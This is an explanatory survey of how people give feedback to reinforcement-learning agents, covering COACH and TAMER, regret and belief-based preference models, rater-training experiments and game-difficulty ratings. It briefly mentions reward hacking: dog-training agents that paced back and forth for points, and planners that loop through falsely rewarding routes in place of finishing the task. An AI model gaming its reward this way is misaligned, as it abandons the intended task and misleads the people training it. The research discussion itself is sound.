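change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, α sets the size of each adjustment and f is the feedback. π(s,a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the agent taking some actions more often than others.

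With this rule, a small reward for staying still makes staying still more likely, however large the earlier rewards were. When the rater stops responding because the agent already behaves well, the policy doesn't change. If TAMER counted that lack of response as a score of zero, it would lower its predicted score for good behaviour.

According to the convergence claim, COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage on average. The advantage is Q minus V, but the proof also holds if V is replaced by any amount that is the same for every action in a given state. Suppose a severe rater gives every action 10 points less. The extra −10 makes each action less likely when the agent takes it. But because the probabilities must add up to one, these changes cancel over many steps. COACH can therefore tolerate a severe rater, or one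 whose standard rises during training, provided the rater holds every action in a given state to the same standard at any one time.

The researchers compared the algorithms on a simulated grid, using feedback from a program. When the program gave the exact advantage, COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 attempts. When it scored actions by fixed standards that ignored the agent's policy, both did well, and TAMER did slightly better. Each algorithm did best with the feedback its designers expected, so the choice between them depends on which kind people actually give.

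For the robot test, a rater used a game controller to give the TurtleBot scores of −1, +1 or +4 while it chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes, including following the ball, backing away from it when it was near, and travelling back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that the rater taught by combining earlier lessons. In one, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. The other required a reward to reinforce actions from much earlier, which TAMER does not support, so that failure is little evidence about reference points.

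The rater in this test was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave larger rewards for larger improvements and reduced them as the robot learned. The test shows that COACH can control a real robot when the rater knows what feedback it needs, but not that an untrained person would give that feedback.

### Does feedback equal the advantage?

The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on the agent's earlier behaviour, but the scores don't fit the advantage closely. When the alright dog took its usual first step, the advantage was about zero, yet participants gave it −18.3 on average. When a previously good dog began the detour, the advantage was negative, so participants who saw this should have given the lowest scores. They gave −10.8 on average, although the difference from the alright group could be chance.

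Participants may have judged the dog partly against its past behaviour and partly against the correct route. They may also have lost patience with a dog that had ignored their feedback for two runs. Raters' feedback may also depend on what they think the agent can learn to do, which later experiments with driving videos tested.

Tapering is weak evidence too, because tired raters also give less feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combined COACH with a neural network to train agents in Minecraft. Feedback fell as the agents improved, and in one task it rose again when an agent briefly forgot what it had learned, which tiredness would not explain. But most of the feedback was criticism of mistakes, and a rater with a fixed standard who mainly punished mistakes would also have given less feedback as mistakes became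 rarer. Feedback also fell when the researchers trained agents with a neural-network version of TAMER. The raters were again two of the authors.

Their raters could give only −1, 0 or +1, which shows whether an action was an improvement but not by how much. In the example with values of 0, 5 and 10, an agent that usually takes the worst action would get +1 for either of the better actions, although their advantages are 5 and 10. The feedback still points towards improvement, but it no longer meets the condition in the convergence proof.

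Arumugam and colleagues also found that the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, and no amount of feedback could change it. The rater could rarely praise a different action because the agent almost never tried one. They added a term to the algorithm that keeps the action probabilities closer to equal, so that a few corrections can change what the agent does.

Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people without special training and had them teach virtual dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. Each dog started next to its home, so the teacher had to drive it away before teaching it to come back. The best possible teacher would need 11 steps on average, whatever the dog's learning settings. People taught relatively well when the dog gave little weight to future rewards and adapted quickly to new feedback, but they still fell short of the best possible teacher.

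This is further evidence that people do not give feedback as a reward to add up over time. It is less clear evidence that their feedback expresses the advantage. An agent that ignores future rewards can learn from the advantage, but it can also learn from feedback that only marks an action as right or wrong, an interpretation called action signalling. Learning quickly would help if the rater's standard changed, because new scores would soon replace old ones. But it would help in this task even if the standard stayed the same, because the rater had to reverse earlier lessons.

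COACH may lose its guarantee if raters give something other than the advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for an action, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matched the rater's intended policy, and the advantage. They accept that COACH should converge with the advantage, but argue that it can settle on a poor policy with the other two because it ignores the discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

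In their example, an agent can go right for 10 points at once, or left for 4 points and another 10 one step later. With a discount factor of γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, so it is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if γ were 1 and always goes left. The argument is less convincing for verdicts of 1 or 0, since an agent that matches the intended policy at every step gets the highest possible score whatever the discount. The problem may also be rare in practice, because behavioural research suggests that people don't typically give immediate rewards.

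Shah, Halpern and colleagues corrected the omission in a variant called E-COACH, which multiplies each update by γ once for every step since the start of the attempt. They proved that it converges with all three kinds of feedback, so designers would not need to know which kind a rater will give. The proof assumes that the rater is consistent, so it does not cover a person who starts by rewarding improvement and later switches to judging actions as right or wrong. The accompanying tests used simulated feedback.

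In *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), 50 people continuously scored agents playing three video games. Ji and Chen plotted short clips of play so that similar clips appeared close together, and found that neighbouring clips often had very different scores. They attribute this to rising expectations, with raters rewarding exploration early on and later demanding progress towards the goal. The pattern was less clear in the bowling game than in the other two, which required more exploration. But the plots don't show whether scores fell over time, as they would if raters' feedback tracked the advantage. Lapses of attention, or differences between clips that the image-processing software missed, could also produce the scatter.

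Their remedy does not require feedback to equal the advantage exactly. They assume that a rater's standard hardly changes within five seconds, so they compare only the ten clips scored in that time, which gives 45 pairs. They count a pair as a tie if its scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, then fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula. Comparing clips scored close together removes the effect of slow changes in the rater's standard, but V also depends on the situation, which can change within five seconds. A clever recovery from a hopeless position may score higher than a careless move from a strong one, even though the careless move leaves the agent better off.

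With high-quality feedback, agents trained on these pairs did better than agents trained on the raw scores. The method also gets more training examples out of each score and ignores tiny differences, so the improvement does not prove that the raters' standards had moved. To test this, researchers would need to show the same rater an identical clip early and late in training.

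## Driving videos: preferences that depend on what raters think the agent can do

A clip of an agent usually ends before the task does, so a rater comparing two clips has to guess what would have happened next, based on how capable they think the agent is. For example, a car speeding toward a sharp bend looks fine if the rater thinks the driver is an expert, but alarming if they think the driver is a beginner. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose a preference model that includes beliefs about the agent's ability, and use driving videos to test whether these beliefs change people's choices.

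### Three ways to score a clip

The Bradley-Terry formula needs one number for each output. A clip contains many actions, so an engineer first has to decide how to reduce it to a single score. Researchers have proposed several rules:

- **Partial return** is the sum of the rewards within the clip, Σ r(s,a).
- **Regret** measures how far the clip falls short of perfect decisions. The score is Σ [Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s)], the sum of the advantages under the best possible policy, which the star denotes. A perfect clip scores 0 and any other clip scores less. Regret is this score with the sign reversed.
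- **The belief-based score** is Σ [Q^b(s,a) − V^b(s)], the sum of the advantages under b, the policy that the rater imagines the agent will follow.

In each case, the score takes the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula.

When a rater imagines a perfect agent, b is the best policy and the belief-based score equals the regret score. A rater who knows exactly how the agent currently behaves gives the advantage that the COACH algorithm needs.

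Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car at a junction. It can take a cliff road, which needs 5 minutes, or an inland road, which needs 10. The car loses 1 point for each minute and another 100 if it falls off the cliff. The rater sees one clip of each road, showing only the first minute. Nothing goes wrong in either clip.

| Preference model | Score of the cliff clip | Score of the inland clip | Probability of preferring the cliff clip |
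|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | −5 | 99% |
| Belief-based, with a 10% chance of falling | −2.5 | +2.5 | 1% |

Both clips have the same partial return because each shows one minute of driving. A perfect driver would never fall, so taking the inland road wastes 5 minutes. But a rater who expects the car to fall one time in ten adds 10 points to the cliff road's expected penalty, for a total of 15, against 10 for the inland road. The two roads are equally good if the chance of falling is 5%, so raters whose estimates are on opposite sides of 5% will choose differently even if they agree about the value of time and safety. The scores of −2.5 and +2.5 assume an imagined driver who takes each road equally often, and any other habit would change both scores by the same amount.

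Pairwise comparisons remove differences in how harshly raters score, but they cannot remove this disagreement. Both clips start at the same junction, so the value of being there cancels out. A rater's opinion of the driver does not cancel out, because it lowers their rating of only one of the roads.

### Evidence that raters look beyond the clip

Most early research on learning from preferences assumed that people judge clips by partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret instead. In their example, a car speeds towards a brick wall in one clip and escapes a crash with a scrape in another. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has lost no points yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

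To see which formula fits real choices, the researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Participants first learned the task by driving the van. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two depending on the road surface. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

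Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip in which the van's prospects improved more from start to finish. The regret formula also predicted choices better, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. It typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, while partial return gave about 54%. Both leave much of what people did unexplained. The map was deliberately complicated enough that participants would struggle to find the best route from most squares, so they could not have followed the regret formula exactly.

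Knox and colleagues calculated the van's prospects as if a perfect driver would take over at the end of each clip, but they did not vary what participants believed about the driver. The better fit shows that people consider what comes after the clip, but not that they assume a perfect driver, since a rater who imagines only a decent one would also prefer the van whose prospects improve.

### The driving study

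Dandekar and colleagues varied what participants had seen of the driver. One group watched a video of a car driving competently, another watched a car crash, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving, so participants could not choose between two clips by checking which car broke the rules.

Of 259 participants, 146 passed the researchers' checks, and the analysis included 46 from each group. The choices of the two groups that had seen a video differed (p = 0.015), with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Cliff's delta pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and takes the share of pairs in which the first person scores higher minus the share in which the second does. A value of 0 means that the groups overlap completely, and 1 means that they do not overlap at all. If there are no ties, 0.31 means that the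 person from the higher-scoring group has the higher score in about 66% of pairs. By a common rule of thumb, this is a small effect, just under the threshold for a medium one.

Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study doesn't show whether the competent car made people bolder, the crash made them more cautious, or both. If each video had caused half of the difference between the two groups, a study of this size would have detected each one's effect only about a quarter of the time. The lack of a significant difference from the control group is therefore weak evidence that a single video has no effect. The main result is also fairly fragile because there were three pairs of groups to compare. If the p-value isn't already corrected for this, the simplest correction multiplies it by three, which gives 0.045.

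The analysis included only answers that participants gave with high confidence. This removes guesses, which would otherwise hide a small effect. But a video may also change which questions people feel confident about. People who have just seen a crash may feel sure about the comparisons that involve danger and unsure about the rest, and the opposite may be true of people who saw a competent car. The groups would then differ partly because their confident answers concerned different pairs of clips. Excluding 44% of the participants carries a similar risk if the videos influenced who passed the checks.

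Even if the difference is real, it may not come from raters' beliefs about this particular car. Watching a crash makes people think about accidents, which may make them prefer cautious driving from anyone. In the earlier experiments with speech and product reviews, items seen beforehand also changed later judgements, though raters didn't have to predict anything. A fourth group could have watched an unrelated car crash. If that group had chosen like the control group, there would be much stronger evidence that beliefs about the agent caused the difference.

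The study establishes that a short video can change which clips raters prefer, even when everyone sees the same clips. Designers often give raters some impression of the system through a demonstration, a description or its reputation, and they rarely record what it was.

### What a mistaken belief costs

Dandekar and colleagues also ask what raters ought to believe. They prove an upper bound on the return an agent can lose when raters' beliefs differ from an ideal set of beliefs, and this bound shrinks as the beliefs get closer to the ideal.

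A simple version of such an argument starts with the true value of each action, given what the agent is really able to do. Suppose the values in the rater's mind are never wrong by more than ε. The rater may overrate a poor action by ε and underrate the best one by ε, so an agent that takes the action with the highest rating can lose up to 2ε in one decision. With a discount factor of γ, the losses over a long task add up to at most

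2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + … = 2ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9 the limit is 20 points, and with γ = 0.99 it is 200. Actual losses can be far smaller, because a false belief matters only when it changes which action looks best. Suppose the car would really fall only 1% of the time, so that the cliff road loses 6 points on average. A rater who believes the risk is 10% sends the car inland, which loses 10 points, 4 more than the cliff road. A rater who believes the risk is 4% is also wrong, but still chooses the cliff road and so loses no extra points.

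The argument assumes that raters follow the belief-based formula, that there are enough comparisons to recover the values they have in mind for every situation, and that the agent then takes the action with the highest value. Human data will satisfy these conditions only roughly.

The third assumption matters because an algorithm can treat the scores as rewards and plan ahead to collect as many as possible, instead of acting on each score separately. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines this for raters who judge by regret. Engineers who assume these raters judge by partial return are fitting advantages without knowing it. If they recover the advantages exactly, planning with them still leads to the same best policy, because the values of the places in between cancel out when the algorithm adds up advantages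 along a route. These values also cancel out for advantages under a policy the rater imagines, as long as the rater understands the road and is wrong only about the driver. So in theory, a planner could still find the best policy when a rater underestimates the agent.

In practice, algorithms make errors when they learn advantages. Knox and colleagues show that these errors can do harm when a route leads back to where it started. If the errors make such a loop appear rewarding, a planner may keep going round it instead of finishing the task, as the dog-training agents did when they paced back and forth for points.

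Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of raters' beliefs in a gridworld, a small map of squares, where the agent's actions sometimes went wrong. They used simulated raters with different beliefs about how reliable the agent was. Assuming a perfect agent was often a mistake, but when the noise in the agent's actions was 0.1, agents trained by raters who believed in perfect action scored 3.11, while those trained by raters with the accurate belief scored 1.47.

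This result complicates the simple advice that raters should know the truth about the agent. A bound limits the harm from a wrong belief but does not guarantee that every gain in accuracy will improve the result. Still, if the accurate belief were also the ideal one and all the assumptions held, no other belief could do better. Either the difference is due to chance, or one of those conditions failed. One possible explanation, which the simulation does not establish, is that with little noise the best route is nearly the same as for a perfect agent, and a rater who ignores the noise gives preferences that are easier to learn from. With more noise, the safe route and the fast route would diverge, and ignoring the noise would do more harm.

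### Making beliefs matter less

Designers could show complete attempts, so that raters don't have to imagine the rest. Knox and colleagues (2022) point out that if two clips start in the same place, run until the task is over and involve no chance events, the regret formula gives the same answer as partial return. The belief-based formula does too, because the rater's estimates cancel out.

This solution fails when outcomes depend on chance. A perfectly consistent rater who sees complete journeys will rank a safe trip along the cliff first, the inland trip second and a fall last, whether a fall loses 20 points or 1,000. With a 10% risk of falling, the cliff road is the better choice at 20 points and a terrible one at 1,000, so the ranking doesn't show which road to take. Knox and colleagues prove the general point with a gamble between a win and a loss of 10. Preferences between outcomes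 reveal their order, but a designer also needs to know how much better or worse they are to decide whether a risk is worth taking. Raters provide some of this information if they hesitate more between options that are close in value, or if they judge the decision instead of its result.

Another approach is to let raters believe what they like and estimate their beliefs along with their goals. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

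Σ r(s,a) + V(final state)

The first part is the reward within the clip, and V is the future reward the rater expects after the clip ends. The algorithm learns r and V as separate functions, then keeps r as the rater's goal and discards V. In the cliff example, a low opinion of the driver would appear in V as a low value for being on the cliff road. Provided the clips included some falls, r would still contain the penalties for a minute and for a fall, and the agent could work out the best road from its own record.

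Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated raters on a 5 × 5 grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one mistakenly believed the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite side. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same goal from both. The method also works if raters judge by partial return, because V can be zero everywhere. Learning through regret recovers the goal only if the rater judges by regret and has correct beliefs about the environment.

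This method needs more data. Even on a grid of 25 squares, the algorithm needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error in the reward function down to a tenth of its range. It learned faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because V then cancels out. The main proof assumes that raters expect the effects of any clip to wear off eventually. That fits a robot wandering around a grid better than a car at the bottom of a cliff. The choices came from a program that followed the formula, so the test doesn't show whether people follow it.

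An algorithm can also rely on false assumptions about the agent that produced the clips. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) criticises regret-based methods for treating every clip as the work of a perfect agent, which can lead them to misattribute the results of bad decisions to bad luck. Its remedy accounts for the policy that produced each clip. This corrects the algorithm's assumption but not the rater's, so a designer may need to address both.

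For chatbots, how much these beliefs matter depends on where the task ends. If a rater compares two complete answers to the same question and nothing follows, the rater has no future behaviour to imagine. In a longer conversation, a reply that asks the user for more details is useful only if the model will use them well, so a rater who doubts this will prefer an immediate answer. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues note that common training methods treat each reply in a conversation as a separate task. They argue that this makes more sense if the learned scores are advantages, since an advantage already includes the effect of a reply on what comes later. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models and argues that it suits feedback on intermediate steps of reasoning. A rater who judges such a step also has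 to consider whether the model can complete the argument from there.

### Showing raters what the agent can do

As a remedy, Dandekar and colleagues propose showing raters representative behaviour of the current agent before they compare clips. This takes little extra work and requires no change to the training algorithm. The driving study suggests that a video can influence choices, but it did not test whether representative videos lead to better-trained agents. The gridworld results give some reason to expect that they do, except at low noise.

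A handful of clips can mislead raters about how often a rare failure happens. If a car falls off the cliff road one time in ten, a rater who watches ten randomly chosen drives has a 35% chance of seeing no fall. A rater who sees none may reasonably conclude that the road is safe. Hand-picking a spectacular fall as one of two examples would make falls seem more common than they are. Stating the failure rate next to the clips would help, at least where the designers have measured it.

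The clips also go out of date as the agent learns. Suppose raters correctly choose the inland road while the risk on the cliff road is 10%. The agent's steering then improves until the risk is 1%, and the cliff road becomes the better choice, but the old comparisons still favour the inland road. An agent trained on those comparisons to avoid the cliff road also gets no practice there, so its record on that road may never improve. Designers would have to collect comparisons on new clips as training proceeds and record which version of the agent each rater had seen. Even then, a rater who knows only the current agent may reject an action that the agent could learn to carry out well. Designers who want raters to judge by what the agent will be able to do after training have to tell them so, and may not know themselves what the agent will be able to do.

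Designers can also train raters to apply a chosen preference model, which is a stronger intervention than telling them about the agent. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish between manipulating raters and informing them so that their beliefs match the agent's abilities. The distinction is easy to apply when accurate beliefs also produce the best agent, but in the gridworld with noise of 0.1 they did not. A designer interested only in the score would have had a reason to tell raters that the agent never makes mistakes. This would be dishonest, and also risky because outside a simulation the designer seldom knows in advance which false belief will help. Choosing clips at random from the agent's recent attempts, rather than by hand, makes it harder to mislead raters, whether deliberately or by accident.

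## Teaching raters the standard that the algorithm assumes

Designers can change the preference model to fit raters, or they can teach raters to choose as the model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach in three ways: showing raters the relevant numbers, training them to follow a rule, and rewording the question.

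A designer might want to teach raters the algorithm's standard even if a formula perfectly described how people judge, because that formula could be hard to use. Partial return, which counts only the points gained within a clip, is easier for an algorithm to learn from than regret, which measures how far the clip falls short of perfect play. With regret, the algorithm has to estimate perfect play again each time it revises its guess about the rewards.

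### A delivery game with known points

The researchers used the delivery-van game from the earlier work on regret. Reaching the destination or hitting a sheep ends the game, and each coin adds 1 point, which cancels the point lost for a move on ordinary road. Participants again learned the point values and drove the van before they compared clips, most of which lasted three moves. The learning algorithm received only their choices, so the researchers could check how well it recovered the point values.

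Suppose one clip shows the van collecting coins while driving away from the destination. It finishes the clip with 0 points and could still gain 40. In the other clip, the van drives straight towards the destination, which leaves it with −3 points and a possible 46 to come. Partial return favours the first clip, by 0 to −3. Regret favours the second, because its best possible final score is 43 instead of 40. (Comparing final scores gives the same answer as comparing regret when both clips start in the same place and nothing depends on chance.)

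The table gives the share of choices in which the rater picked the clip that the target rule ranks higher. The same-game training experiment and the first question experiment used the same 500 pairs of clips. The other experiments used different clips, so their percentages can't be compared directly with those from any other experiment.

| Intervention | Target rule | Match in control group | Match with intervention | Learned policies, compared with control |
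|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
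| Reworded question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Reworded question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Reworded question, game with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

For the last column, the researchers split each set of choices into batches and fitted a reward function to each batch using the target formula. They then computed the best policy for each function and counted how often it was near-optimal in the real game, meaning it achieved more than 90% of perfect play's improvement over random moves. They judged these results from graphs, without statistical tests.

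### Numbers on the screen

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return while they compared clips, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw no numbers. Nobody told the first two groups to use the numbers, but in both, about three-quarters of choices matched the corresponding rule.

Designers can't normally do this, because calculating the numbers requires the true reward function. If they had it, they could train the agent on it directly and wouldn't need raters. As a proof of concept, the experiment showed that people's choices can move a long way towards either rule.

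### Training and a change of game

In the second experiment, ten people trained on each rule and ten others had no training. Trainees learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", and practised on three clips with feedback. They then judged three sets of six pairs. Before the second set they saw a worked example, and before the third they learned which mistakes to avoid. In both sets, they found out after each choice whether it was correct. Everyone then compared 50 new pairs without feedback.

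The researchers asked the trained groups which path scored higher on the measure they had learned, but asked the control group which path they preferred. The results therefore combine the effects of training and question wording.

Partial-return training had a large effect on choices, but the policies learned from them were worse than the control group's. The clips probably caused much of this problem. If an algorithm wrongly adds 2 points to every move, each three-move clip gains 6 points, so comparisons between clips don't change. But driving on ordinary road then earns 1 point per move instead of costing 1, so the best policy is to drive around forever. Pairs in which one clip ends early can reveal the error, because the shorter clip gains fewer extra points. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs in which one van reached the destination early, the partial-return formula produced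 near-optimal policies more often.

The partial-return formula also produced good policies when applied to preferences from people trained on regret. Earlier work on mistaking advantages for rewards explains that planning with advantages can still lead to the best policy. A designer who wants to use the simpler formula may therefore do better with raters who judge by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave this possibility to future research, but if it holds, making raters match the formula isn't always the best way to improve the agent.

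In a follow-up experiment closer to real use, participants trained on the van game, then learned the points for a new spaceship game and compared clips from it. A designer could train raters the same way with any practice game whose rewards are known. The partial-return rule carried over well to the new game, but the regret rule did not. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate (2.4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, against 1.2) and felt less able to work out the number they had been taught to calculate (4.6 out of 7, against 6.0). The researchers suspect that calculating regret and learning a second game tired them out, and suggest teaching people to judge decisions by intuition instead.

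The regret group's choices matched the rule no better than the control group's, but policies learned from the regret group's choices still improved. The training may have changed which mistakes people made, or the difference between the policies may be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

Designers can reword the question without training raters or knowing the true reward. In the third experiment, three groups of nine people each answered a different question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", the partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The partial-return wording moved choices about ten percentage points towards the partial-return rule. The regret wording made no clear difference to choices, but policies improved with both wordings.

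In another version, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place, so regret differed from the change in expected return, which is the points gained in a clip plus the change in the van's prospects. A van far from its destination may be right to enter a tunnel and still land on a sheep. Its regret is zero because the decision was good, but the change in expected return is very negative because the outcome was terrible. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the change in expected return. It had no significant effect on how well their choices fitted that formula, but it made them fit the regret formula significantly better. Designers therefore need to test a new wording before they rely on it.

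### How strong the evidence is

The statistical tests treat every choice as independent, although each person in the training and question experiments made about 50. Dandekar and colleagues avoided this problem in the driving study by averaging each participant's answers. If choices by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, 500 choices from ten people would contain about as much information as 85 independent ones. The 22-point gap from partial-return training would still be clear, but the 7-point gain from regret training and the 10-point gain from rewording would not.

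Exclusions are another weakness. The researchers removed 19 of 49 participants from the first training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first question experiment for misunderstanding the game or preferring to hit a sheep. They lost the records of whom they had excluded from the experiment with numbers on the screen. In the first training experiment, they removed only 1 of the 11 people who learned regret, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups, so regret training may simply have taught people the game better.

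Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this kind of learning had little effect on their results. If the interventions had only taught people the points, their choices should have fitted both formulas better. Instead, choices by people trained on partial return fitted the regret formula worse than the control group's did. This is good evidence that partial-return training taught a rule, but it is less convincing for regret training, where the gain was small and a better understanding of the game could explain part of it.

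### Does the training change what raters value?

A rater trained on partial return will choose the van with the coins even if they think the other van drove better. The objection is that the designer then gets the answer they taught the rater to give and no longer knows what the rater wants. Participants' reports give this objection some support. In the first training experiment, participants rated how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 among people trained on partial return and 6.3 among those trained on regret.

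The researchers reply that they are changing how people express their values in a choice, not the values themselves. In their lottery example, a person judging by partial return will say that winning is better than losing, and the same person judging by regret will say that buying a ticket is a bad decision. Both answers come from the same values, and a designer learns more from collecting both than from either alone. On this view, it doesn't matter that raters think partial return is the wrong way to judge the whole drive, because the algorithm uses their answers only as information about the points gained so far.

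The reply is sound if raters apply the rule to their own values. These experiments can't establish whether they do, because the researchers supplied the values. A sheep, for example, counted as minus 50 points regardless of the participant's own view. The policies were mostly better, which suggests that the training can preserve information about a known set of points, but doesn't show that it would also preserve a rater's own opinions.

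To test this, researchers would need a task on which people already have opinions. They could train one group to judge by partial return and another by regret, then learn a reward function from each group's judgements with the matching formula. If training changes only how people express their values, both functions should favour the same behaviour, and untrained people who watch complete attempts should prefer it too.

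The reply also assumes that raters already have settled values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question, especially when it concerns values. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Those raters may also have held different views from the rest, so the reversals alone don't prove that they lacked real preferences. But where a preference does depend on the question's wording, there is no neutral version of it for training to preserve.

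### Language models

No independent team appears to have published a replication or trained a language model's raters in this way. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) makes the related argument that preference measurement should be treated as an interface design problem before a modelling problem. Its study of 360 people compares six rating and ranking interfaces on text summaries and image colours, but does not teach raters a preference model.

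Because RLHF for language models mostly treats each answer as a separate task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful when the models make long sequences of decisions.

Whether such training is appropriate depends on why the designers want human judgements. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence about some fact or about the community's views, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Worked examples suit raters who extend the designers' judgement, but Coyne argues that they suppress the independence that gives representatives of the public their authority.

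Developers have differed on how much to guide raters. Coyne cites a 2022 paper in which OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning their InstructGPT models to their own preferences, and favoured raters who agreed with them. For a paper from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Coyne's objection applies most clearly to examples that teach raters which outputs are good. Training in a preference model is meant to teach only which aspects of the behaviour to judge, but in conversations it can be hard to teach that without also teaching which replies are good. Suppose designers tell raters to judge each reply by its immediate effect. A rater who dislikes a comforting reply because it may make the user dependent on the chatbot can no longer express that concern, and the reward model can learn it only if other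 examples show the dependence. Practising on an unrelated game is safer, since its scoring does not teach raters which chatbot replies are good, but regret training did not carry over to a new game.

Outsiders can check how a developer instructed its raters only if the developer publishes the instructions and training materials. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) examined OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that current disclosures about RLHF are too limited for people with different values to evaluate the resulting systems properly.

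## Ratings of difficulty: difficult for whom

A problem can be hard for a child and easy for a mathematician, so a difficulty rating means little unless the rater knows whose difficulty to judge. Designers often don't say whose. If the question is "How difficult is this?", a rater may think of their own attempt, the students they teach, or people in general, while the designers may want to know how often a particular language model will fail.

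Kristensen, Burelli and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Game Difficulty Prediction Using Factorization Machines*, distinguish two meanings of difficulty in games. It can be a property of the game, based on its goal and obstacles, or a relation between the game and a player with a certain skill and history. Designers of puzzle games commonly measure difficulty by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. But in the mobile game Lily's Garden, some players needed more than 30 attempts at a level that others passed quickly, so the average pass rate describes few players well.

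Measured difficulty is the failure rate of a stated group of solvers. Perceived difficulty is a person's opinion of how hard they found a task or how hard others would find it. The two are related, since people who keep failing usually call a game hard, but designers can't assume that one can replace the other.

### Game levels balanced by scripted agents

*It might be balanced, but is it actually good?* (Rupp, Puddu and colleagues, 2024) compares a program-based measure of balance with the opinions of human players. In the game, two players compete for food and water on a 6 × 6 grid. A player wins by collecting five units of food or by outliving the opponent. The designers call a level "balanced" when two scripted agents win equally often, and a program trained by reinforcement learning swaps the tiles of an unfair level until they do.

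The researchers tested four pairs of levels on 71 people, mostly students and academic staff. Each person played the balanced and unbalanced versions of one level against a scripted agent, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each game they rated how easily they and their opponent could move, and how much food and water each had near the start. The researchers coded the answers from −2 to 2, with 0 as the ideal. People rated the second version by comparing it with the first, and the researchers added this answer to the earlier score.

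Many ratings moved in the intended direction. In one level, swapping a single water tile raised the median rating of the player's water supply from −1.5 to 0. In another, the rating of the player's movement went from −2 to 0, while food went from −1.5 (too little) to 1 (slightly too much). Nine of the 24 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Only two would remain significant after the simplest correction for making 24 comparisons.

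Other ratings moved away from the ideal. In the first level, players thought the opponent's food supply was about right before balancing and too small afterwards. In the third, the median for the opponent's movement rose from 1 to 2, which was further from the ideal of 0 but equal to the player's own rating. By the designers' standard this may well be an improvement, because balance requires the two sides to have equal chances, not ideal amounts of anything.

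The fourth pair reused the balanced level from the second pair and compared it with a version that the program had made unfair again. Ratings from the 12 people who played this pair showed no statistically significant difference, although a group that small would reveal only a large one. They gave the reused level's food supply a median of −1, whereas the 20 people in the second group had given it a 1. The second group had compared it with a level where food seemed very scarce, which could have made the supply look generous. This is only weak evidence that players used the other level as a reference point, because the groups were small and contained different people, and adding a comparison to an earlier score may have produced some of the gap.

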